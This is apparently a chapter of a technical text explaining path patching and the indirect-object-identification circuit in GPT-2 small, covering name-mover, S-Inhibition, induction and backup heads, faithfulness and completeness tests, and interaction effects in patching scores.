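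Severing MLPs freezes them while attention runs, so the remaining effect has bypassed the frozen MLPs, whereas in path patching it has bypassed the other heads and may have passed through MLPs. A direct path in path patching can therefore include, unnoticed, an MLP that severing would show to be essential to an answer.

Freezing the other heads also keeps a sender's change in the residual stream of the token where the sender wrote it, because no other head can carry the change to another position. If the receiver reads from the stream at END, the sender must write at END to affect it. Researchers can therefore trace a route backwards one position at a time.

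When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs one at a time, only the first had a large effect, and removing it reversed the sign of the logit difference. But knocking out the other 11 together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model then preferred the wrong name. This may simply be general damage from removing so many MLPs at once, or the MLPs may contribute along the direct paths in ways the search can't detect. Wang and colleagues left this question open.

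### Heads that write the answer

The search starts at the output. The receiver is the final state at END, and each head in turn is the sender at the same position. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Corrupting what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 send to the final state lowered the logit difference sharply, while doing the same to heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. (Wang and colleagues present the individual path effects as heat maps, without listing the values.)

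A large effect on this path shows that a head's output helps decide between the two names, but not how. The three heads whose patching lowered the logit difference attend mostly to the indirect object, with an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues guessed that each head copies the name it attends to, and tested this in two ways.

They first compared the attention a head gives to a name with how strongly the head's output favours that name as the next word. For a name N, the second quantity is

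score = h(X) · W_U[N]

where h(X) is the head's output on prompt X, and W_U[N] is the vector by which the model converts its final state into a logit for N. Over 500 samples, the correlation between attention and score was above 0.81. The score leaves out the final layer norm, so its scale is only approximate.

The other test measures whether a head would copy any name, even one it doesn't normally attend to. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices as though the head were attending only to that position, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name was among the top five tokens. It was above 95% for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These tests support the label "name mover" well, because the copy score comes from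 the head's weights and doesn't depend on the corrupted sentences.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. With the sign of the weights reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that these heads hedge the model's prediction, which would reduce its loss when the answer is wrong. They did not test this explanation.

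Wang and colleagues first found the heads by their effect on the answer, then examined their attention patterns. This order matters because a search that begins with attention patterns can pick out the wrong heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for name-mover patterns in three models of about a billion parameters. In one of them, removing only the matching heads improved IOI accuracy by 7 percentage points.

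Freezing the other heads gives this first step an advantage over an ordinary knockout. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, other heads compensated for much of the loss. Frozen heads cannot compensate in the third pass, so the measured effect is what each head contributes while the rest of the model behaves normally.

### Heads that steer the name movers

A name mover would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the model must somehow direct the head's attention to the right name. An earlier head could influence a name mover's values, keys or query. Wang and colleagues searched only for influence through the queries. They set the values aside because the name movers appear simply to copy the tokens they attend to, and the keys because the indirect object comes early in the sentence, where its keys can't depend on which name is repeated later.

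The argument about keys holds for "Mary" and the first "John", since no position in a GPT model can attend to later ones. It doesn't cover the second "John" (S2), where the model can detect the repetition and could store a signal that changes the keys and reduces the name movers' attention to that position. Path patching to the name movers' keys at S2 would test this.

The receivers in the second step are the queries of the three name movers at END, and the senders are earlier heads at END. Patching the paths from four of these earlier heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, significantly lowered the logit difference. As a separate check, Wang and colleagues patched all four paths at once, and the name movers' attention shifted from the indirect object to the first "John". They called these four heads S-Inhibition heads because the heads normally keep the name movers from attending to the subject.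 *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later used path patching on GPT-2 medium and found inhibition heads that act on mover heads there too.

Measuring attention directly is a useful addition, because the logit difference in the fourth pass reflects more than the name movers. Changing their queries can affect every later head, including the negative name movers. The effect of patching a single S-Inhibition head may also understate its importance, since the other three still send their clean outputs.

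An S-Inhibition head could also matter to a name mover in another way, by changing how much a given name-mover output counts in the final logits. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this by setting the outputs of both heads. Writing Y(u, v) for the logit difference when the S-Inhibition head's output is u and the name mover's is v, with 0 for the clean output, they calculated

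T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is zero if the two heads' effects add. Over 31 runs with different head pairs and prompts, the root mean square of T had a median of 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect. The largest deviation for any single combination in each run had a median of 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the deviations were again small.

The experiment doesn't test the query route, because it fixes the name mover's output, which keeps the S-Inhibition head from changing it. It does suggest that the two heads interact little downstream of the name mover. If they interact strongly in ordinary use, it is mainly because the S-Inhibition head changes the name mover's output, which is consistent with the query path that Wang and colleagues found.

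### Telling position signals from token signals

The S-Inhibition heads attend mainly from END to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They could pass on two kinds of signal from there. A token signal would contain the name itself, causing the name movers to avoid "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal would contain the location of the first "John", causing the name movers to avoid that position regardless of which name is there. Both signals have the same effect on an ordinary prompt.

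Wang and colleagues separated the token and position signals by running the model on altered sentences and patching the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into the run on the original sentence. If the altered sentence swaps John and Mary at the start but still has John giving the drink, the token signal still refers to John, but the position signal now points to the first name instead of the second. In the original sentence, the first name is Mary.

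For this step they used ordinary activation patching, overwriting the complete outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads and recomputing everything that followed. They argue that path patching would have been unsuitable because the outputs of the negative and backup name movers depend on those of earlier heads in the same classes, and freezing the heads would remove these interactions from the measurement. The drawback is that the results cover every route out of the S-Inhibition heads, including any that avoid the name movers' queries.

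Wang and colleagues built six sets of sentences by combining the two possible position signals with three kinds of token signal. The table illustrates each set by an order of names, where Anna and Peter stand for random names. The last column gives the values of a formula they fitted to the results.

| Names in the altered sentence | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
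|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna, Peter, Peter | Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | Inverted | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Peter, Anna, Peter | Inverted | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The formula is

logit difference ≈ 2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok

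where S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and S_tok is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. Position counts for more than twice as much as the token. Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John", but inverting the token signal alone is not.

With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary". The name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two signals account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

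The reported mean error of the fit is 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values lie above the fitted ones, which suggests that the fit is missing a constant. An ordinary least-squares fit to the table gives the same two coefficients plus a constant of 0.28, and lowers the mean error to about 3%. A small positive constant would make sense, since only the S-Inhibition outputs come from the altered sentence and any route around them would still favour Mary. But it may be specific to this sample. When Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment for *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, they obtained 0.048 + 2.005·S_pos + 0.768·S_tok, in which position again has the larger coefficient but the constant is close to zero.

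The two signals have roughly additive effects, so each works largely regardless of the other. Inverting the token signal lowers the logit difference by 1.78 when the position signal is original and by 2.17 when the position signal is inverted. If the name movers responded only when both signals agreed, as in an AND gate, inverting one signal would matter much less once the other was inverted.

The content of the position signal is less clear. Wang and colleagues expect it to be mostly relative, giving the distance between the two occurrences of "John". As evidence, they patched in S-Inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moves both occurrences later without changing the distance between them. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after. Makelov and colleagues instead describe the signal as an instruction to avoid either the first or the second name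 in the opening clause. The longer opening can't distinguish these descriptions because it preserves both the distance and the order of the names. Adding words between S1 and S2 would change the distance but keep the order.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition heads write information about the position of the first "John", but they mostly attend to the second (S2), so some earlier head must already have brought that information to S2. The third step of the search therefore uses the values of the S-Inhibition heads at S2 as receivers and earlier heads that write at S2 as senders.

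Four heads significantly lowered the logit difference along this path, and their attention patterns fall into two groups. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues call them duplicate-token heads because they hypothesize that these heads detect an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy its position. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, here "went". This is the pattern of an induction head, which, after A B … A, attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token.

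To check these roles outside the IOI task, Wang and colleagues used sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence. They were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token correctly.

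The check on random sequences fits the duplicate-token heads' role in the circuit quite well, but it fits the induction heads' role less well. Induction heads usually predict the token that followed last time, here "went", which doesn't help choose between Mary and John. In this circuit, their output seems to matter because it depends on where the first "John" was. The check confirms that they are induction heads in the ordinary sense, but not that they can produce a position signal, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they produce one.

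Wang and colleagues got better evidence by patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, using the same altered sentences as before. When the position signal was altered, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When the repeated name was different but stood in the same place, the drop was less than 8% as large. The duplicate-token and induction heads thus supply nearly all of the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-Inhibition heads can presumably copy the name directly from the state at S2, which starts out as the embedding of "John".

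Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to examine whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens to each other, or whether these heads copy positional information. They give the same reason for not fully analyzing the induction heads' weights.

### One head, two opposite effects

The values determine what an S-Inhibition head picks up at S2, while the keys help determine how much it attends there. Wang and colleagues searched for heads that act through these keys and found three new ones that help the model: 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Their attention patterns are less clear. Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first but also to words in between, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to the word after the first "John", among others. Wang and colleagues call them fuzzy duplicate-token and fuzzy induction heads, and suggest that they amplify the position signal by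 drawing the S-Inhibition heads' attention to S2. Head 0.10 did not stand out on random tokens, but on ordinary web text it attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model choose the right name through the S-Inhibition heads' values but hinder it through their keys. Patching the whole output of either head would give only the combined effect of these and any other routes, and a head whose routes canceled out would appear to have no effect. Path patching can find both effects because it treats a head's keys and values as separate receivers. Patching the paths into the S-Inhibition heads' queries had no significant effect.

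### Heads that prepare the induction match

An induction head at the second "John" attends to "went" because "went" follows an earlier "John". The embedding of "went" doesn't contain this information, so an earlier head must have written it there. In the last step of the search, the receivers are the induction heads' keys at S1+1, the position of "went", and the senders are earlier heads at the same position.

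Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the main effects, and corrupting either path lowered the logit difference. Both attend mainly to the previous token. On random sequences, their average attention to it was the highest of any heads in the model, which strongly supports calling them previous-token heads. They copy information about "John" to the position of "went", where the induction heads' queries at the second "John" (S2) can match it. Path patching to these queries had no significant effect, so it gave no evidence that other heads help by shaping them, a mechanism known from earlier work on GPT-2.

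### The assembled circuit

Read in the direction of the computation, the search gives the following circuit.

| Class | Heads | Position | Receives the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | S2 | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| Fuzzy duplicate-token | 0.10 | S2 | Keys of the S-Inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
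| Fuzzy induction | 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | Keys of the S-Inhibition heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Final state, in favour of the copied name |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Final state, against the copied name |

Including eight backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads, 18% of the model's total. Wang and colleagues also count each head only at the position where it is active, which makes the circuit 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They place the fuzzy heads in the duplicate-token and induction classes, for a total of seven classes. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* in the ICLR 2023 listing gives 28 heads, but the full text gives 26 and lists 26 individually.

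Each path-patching experiment isolates one link in this circuit, from a sender to its receivers. Everything after the receivers is recomputed, so the change can reach the logits by any available route. For example, patching the path from head 4.11 to the induction heads' keys lowers the logit difference, which shows that those keys matter to the answer. This result alone doesn't establish that the effect then passed through the S-Inhibition heads' values and the name movers' queries. That chain is inferred from links that Wang and colleagues measured separately.

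This inference can fail if, for example, an induction head uses its keys to attend to the right word but then affects the answer mainly through a later component outside the diagram, while its effect on the S-Inhibition heads depends on other inputs. The experiment with altered position signals makes this less likely for the middle of the chain, because tracing the same information through two classes of head showed effects of nearly equal size. There is no comparable experiment for the previous-token heads.

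Wang and colleagues also tested the account by predicting that if the model works by detecting repetition, repeating the indirect object as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

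The prediction was right about the direction of the change, but the model still chose the correct name about three times out of four. The simple rule can't select a name for these prompts, because discarding every repeated name leaves none. Some other information must favour Mary, and it may lie outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that on these prompts the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which they don't do on the original or corrupted prompts. Their path-patching experiments compared only those two kinds of prompt, so they could not have shown how the model handles this pattern.

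## Backup heads and interactions that the IOI paths miss

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three of GPT-2 small's name movers at once to check that path patching had not missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model should fail without these heads if they write the answer.

Wang and colleagues then removed the name movers and repeated the path-patching search for heads that act directly on the final state. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also did less harm, and one of them, 10.7, now helped. Among the heads that belonged to no other class, they kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

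The name "backup name mover" fits some of the eight heads better than others. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second. The heads were selected by their effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown. The knockout can't change the output of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because two of the name movers are in the same layer, where heads run in parallel, and the third is in layer 10.

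### Why freezing hides the backups

Path patching freezes the other heads, so a name mover's score doesn't show how well the model would perform without that head. A backup head that writes little in an ordinary run will also get a low score when it is the sender.

This blind spot isn't specific to path patching. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed alone. They therefore measure each head's effect twice:

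growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it while they are present

Here "effect" means the size of the change in the model's whole output distribution. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their effect grew when the three name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best ranking based only on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure for the growth ranking fell to about 40%, so the growth reflects the loss of the name movers in particular.

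A freezing experiment also tested the backups directly. After the name movers were removed, the heads picked out by the ranking were held at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell sharply. Without freezing, the model had still favored the correct name because these heads changed their outputs.

Freezing other heads doesn't prevent every kind of compensation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. They compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens.

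Possibly 30% of it comes from the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a scaling factor. With S as that factor before the removal and S′ as the factor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution

Removing a useful head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the layer-norm scale falls from S to S′ and the remaining contributions are amplified. Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, although no other component has changed its output. The effect on a logit difference of 3.56 is much smaller, since 2% of it is 0.07. Rushing and Nanda attribute another part of self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written. Path patching recomputes both layer norms and MLPs, so its "direct"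 effects can include both kinds of compensation.

### Spare parts or counterweights

It isn't clear why models have backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that attention layers compensate for each other in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

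Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they vary its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes the two answers, to −1, its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. In this range, the contribution of a later unit roughly follows a straight line:

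contribution = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal in every ordinary run, and removing the signal only removes that opposition. Most of the evidence comes from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false, where 68 of 81 units had a slope reliably different from zero. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

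This account fits head 10.7 well, which opposes the answer in ordinary runs and stops doing so when the name movers are removed. It explains IOI in general less completely, because three of the ten heads don't follow the line. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their intermediate measurements show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

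Wang and colleagues learned from the backup heads that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out parts that matter. They therefore set three tests, all of which use F, the average logit difference that remains after a knockout. A knockout replaces a head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would preserve the fact that one name is repeated.

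Faithfulness compares the full model with the circuit alone. The model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 0.46 lower, keeping 87% of the performance. A simpler 13-head circuit without the backups, negative name movers and fuzzy heads scores only 0.1 lower than the model. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

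|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

When K is the three name movers, the model still does well without them, but a circuit that also lacks the backup heads does not. Wang and colleagues couldn't test every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The full circuit's scores were low when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to maximize the score, reached 3.09. This is 87% of the model's full logit difference, which matches the faithfulness percentage by coincidence.

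One of the sets that greedy search found combines name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with induction heads 5.5 and 5.8 and previous-token head 2.2. It is hard to tell from such mixtures what the circuit is missing. The 13-head version did clearly worse than the full circuit on random sets and whole classes, but about equally badly under greedy search. Adding the backups had closed the gap that prompted the test but not others. Gong and colleagues later took an incomplete version of the circuit and added the heads with the most growth, which reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

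The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. For every head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K such that removing the head after K changes F noticeably. Every head passed, but some barely did. Removing backup head 9.0 after the other name movers and the negative heads lowered F from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the model's score. The test counts changes in either direction, so passing shows that a head has an effect but not that it helps. For example, removing 9.6 after the other two name movers raised F from 1.91 to 2.11.

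### How much does the circuit really recover?

The minimality results also include a figure of 2.62 for the intact circuit, which would be 74% of the model's score rather than 87%. Other tests have produced much larger differences.

Variengien, the second author of the IOI study, later applied causal scrubbing, which replaces everything that should be irrelevant under a given explanation with values from other inputs. The first test kept the circuit's attention paths, including any MLPs along them, and gave every other path values from a sentence with different names. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. The second test kept only the direct links between heads inside the circuit, and the average fell to 0.83, or 22%. The standard deviation across prompts was 2.13 in both tests, so many individual results were far from these averages.

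Scrubbing is stricter than the original test in two ways. First, it substitutes values from another sentence, which can push the model towards a specific wrong answer, while the original test substitutes an average, which mostly removes information. Second, scrubbing controls paths instead of heads. In the original test, the name movers could still receive the induction heads' correct output directly, even though the circuit includes no such connection. Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of paths for this task, but that many other paths mattered too.

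Controlling connections can also push the faithfulness figure above 100%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, replaced the values on every connection outside the circuit instead of replacing whole heads. In a forum post of the same name, they put the result at close to 150%, meaning that the circuit as drawn gives the right name a larger advantage than the model does. Since the aim is to match the model, 150% is no better than 50%.

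Several smaller choices also affect the score. It is lower when the values come from single prompts rather than averages, and when the circuit's heads aren't restricted to particular token positions. It is higher for prompts that mention the subject first. It also rises with the number of prompts in the average, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts is still biased toward particular wrong names.

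The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's mean by the model's gives 100%, but dividing on each prompt gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. On the real prompts, the second gives substantially higher values because a few prompts where the model's logit difference is small have percentages in the tens of thousands.

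The variation across prompts is a more serious problem than the choice of average. A circuit can recover 87% overall by overshooting on some sentences and failing on others. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which the circuit and model differ most, and found that the IOI circuit departs from the model even on ordinary sentences from the IOI task.

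Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of removal partly defines the task. If a test sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit must include the components that lead the model to predict a name. If the test substitutes averages over similar sentences, those averages already contain the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to choose between the names. Neither method is wrong, but the percentage of performance a circuit recovers means little unless the removal method is reported with it.

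### Prompts with both names repeated

A knockout can also add information to the circuit that the full model doesn't have. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used prompts that repeat the indirect object in an extra remark about Mary, like those Wang and colleagues had used to cause errors. They also tried prompts that mention Mary three times.

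| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The full model performs worse on the altered prompts, but the circuit's performance barely changes because of how the test isolates it. The circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads work at the second "John", so the knockout keeps their output there and replaces it at the second "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads then receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit, whereas in the full model it divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

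This also explains part of what Wang and colleagues left open about such prompts. Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on them and found the same 26 heads, with ten more connections for the second "Mary" and another ten for the third. The extended circuits recovered about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The connections from "Mary" lower the score because they make the S-Inhibition heads suppress the right answer.

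The order of the names helps explain why the model still usually answers correctly. On the prompts with two Marys, its logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, so it is a likely source of the preference for the first name. The heads in the circuit thus seem to be the right ones for more kinds of sentences than the original rule covers, but the isolated circuit misrepresents each head's role.

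### The interaction inside a noising score

A component's measured effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and backup heads are one case of this general problem. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues formalize this dependence and trace it to the recanting witness, a term from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl's work for a variable that passes different values along different paths. When a researcher corrupts one head in a clean run, that head acts as if the incoming stream were corrupted, while the residual connection and the other heads in the layer carry the clean version. Later nonlinear steps then combine the two.

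Write Y(rest, component) for the output, with each entry either clean or corrupted. The interaction is

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Restoring the component in a corrupted run measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Noising a component in a clean run measures Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted), which equals PIE + INT. Restoring its clean value in a corrupted run measures the path-specific effect through the component, because everything that bypasses it stays corrupted.

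The connection from attention to the MLP in the toy network is a numerical example. The clean output is 5 and the corrupted output is 0. Restoring only this connection raises the corrupted output to 1, so its pure effect is 1. Corrupting only this connection lowers the clean output to 3, so its noising effect is 2. The difference between the two effects is the interaction, 5 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 1.

For a real model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction depends on how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is:

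INT = δ_Mᵀ · H · δ_B

Here δ_M and δ_B are the two changes, and H contains the second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the effects of the two changes on the output add, the interaction is zero.

Prompts that differ little should therefore produce little interaction, and noising and restoration should rank heads similarly. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. With three random names, as in the original study, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. This also explains why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up in their gender-bias data, where the paired prompts differed by a single word.

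### What each score misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The table gives some of the results in logit-difference units.

| Head | Class | Pure effect (restoration) | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
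| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Restoring head 9.9 in an otherwise corrupted run has a larger effect than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run (noising) barely hurts performance, so it drops to 12th place. Noising also makes head 9.6 look harmful. The four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions too. They rank between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th of 144 heads by noising.

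Restoration has the opposite weakness. An induction head can't help the model find a repeated name in a sentence where no name is repeated, so restoring it there does almost nothing. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while restoration ranks only one of them that high, head 5.5, in 19th place.

A negative interaction doesn't prove that a head is a backup for the name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all three name movers together, the noising effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 barely changed. The effect of 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of 11.2 switched from −0.36 to 0.24. The effect of 10.7 changed more, from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the compensation may therefore come from a head that stops opposing the answer, as the counterweight account predicts, and less from heads that start copying the name.

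This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' success in identifying the backups by growth, but the measures differ. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and recorded changes anywhere in the output distribution, so a head could gain influence on many tokens without changing the margin between Mary and John. The eight heads could also rank high as a group even if some of them grew little.

### Removing more heads and losing less

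Interactions between groups of heads can make a larger knockout less harmful than a smaller one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from three-name prompts, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads. The larger knockout did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual pairs can't account for the result.

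The other 118 heads have opposite effects in the two situations. With the circuit intact, corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally help. With the circuit already corrupted, corrupting them raises it by 1.08, because their clean outputs were pushing the model towards John. The difference between the two effects is an interaction of −2.52, and the total works out as

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

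apart from rounding. A score for the circuit and a score for the remaining heads, measured separately, would have predicted a loss of about 6.2.

### Interaction with frozen components

These experiments patch whole heads and let everything downstream change in response. Path patching restricts those changes but doesn't eliminate interaction. The identity for INT involves only subtraction, so it also holds for a single connection. The toy connection has an interaction of 1 even though the MLP's other input stays fixed, because the patched and fixed values combine inside the nonlinear step.

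Freezing removes the response of other heads between the sender and the receiver. If the receiver is the final state, no other head can respond, and only MLPs and layer norms can combine the sender's change with the rest of the stream nonlinearly. This is probably why Wang and colleagues found large effects for heads 9.6 and 9.9, which noising the whole heads would have hidden.

If the receiver is a query, key or value, the later components are recomputed in the last pass rather than frozen. Corrupting the path from an S-Inhibition head to the name movers' queries changes what the name movers write. The backup and negative name movers can then change their outputs in response, and the measured effect includes those changes. Attention also depends on the match between a query and a key, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, whichever heads the experimenter has frozen.

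Head 4.11 shows why the clean baseline was important for the search. It writes information about "John" at the position of "went", which is useful only if a second "John" later supplies a matching query. A sentence with three different names has no such query, so restoring this path alone should have almost no effect. The whole-head figures, 0.001 for restoration and 0.451 for noising, fit that explanation. Path patching that restored paths in corrupted runs would probably have missed the previous-token heads, and perhaps much of the circuit before the S-Inhibition heads.

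### Interaction as a diagnostic

Subtracting the interaction from a noising score leaves the restoration score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against treating this as a correction, since it would remove most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing prompts that produce little interaction has the same drawback. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three random names.

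They recommend reporting the interaction as a result in its own right. A large value indicates that a head's importance depends on the prompts or on other heads, and the sign partly indicates how. Negative values are typical of name movers and the backups that resemble them, while positive values are typical of heads that depend on other heads working.

A single head's interaction value doesn't identify the heads it depends on. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive values, but for different reasons. Removing an S-Inhibition head makes the induction heads less useful, because the two form a chain. Removing S-Inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring pairs of heads, and groups of three or more can have further interactions that can't be measured from pairs alone. The averages also hide large differences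 between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than its mean.

Testing components in pairs can still reveal overlap that nobody has looked for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small's early MLPs on a task where the model completes a year that must be later than one in the prompt. Removing MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Earlier work on this task described these MLPs but did not test them together, so it could not have shown that each partly compensates for the other's removal.

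## Testing a full set of paths for induction heads

Wang and colleagues measured the links of the IOI circuit one at a time and inferred that they form chains from the names to the answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted path patching to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher lists every path that is supposed to matter, feeds all the other paths a different input, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the list is missing at least one path that matters.

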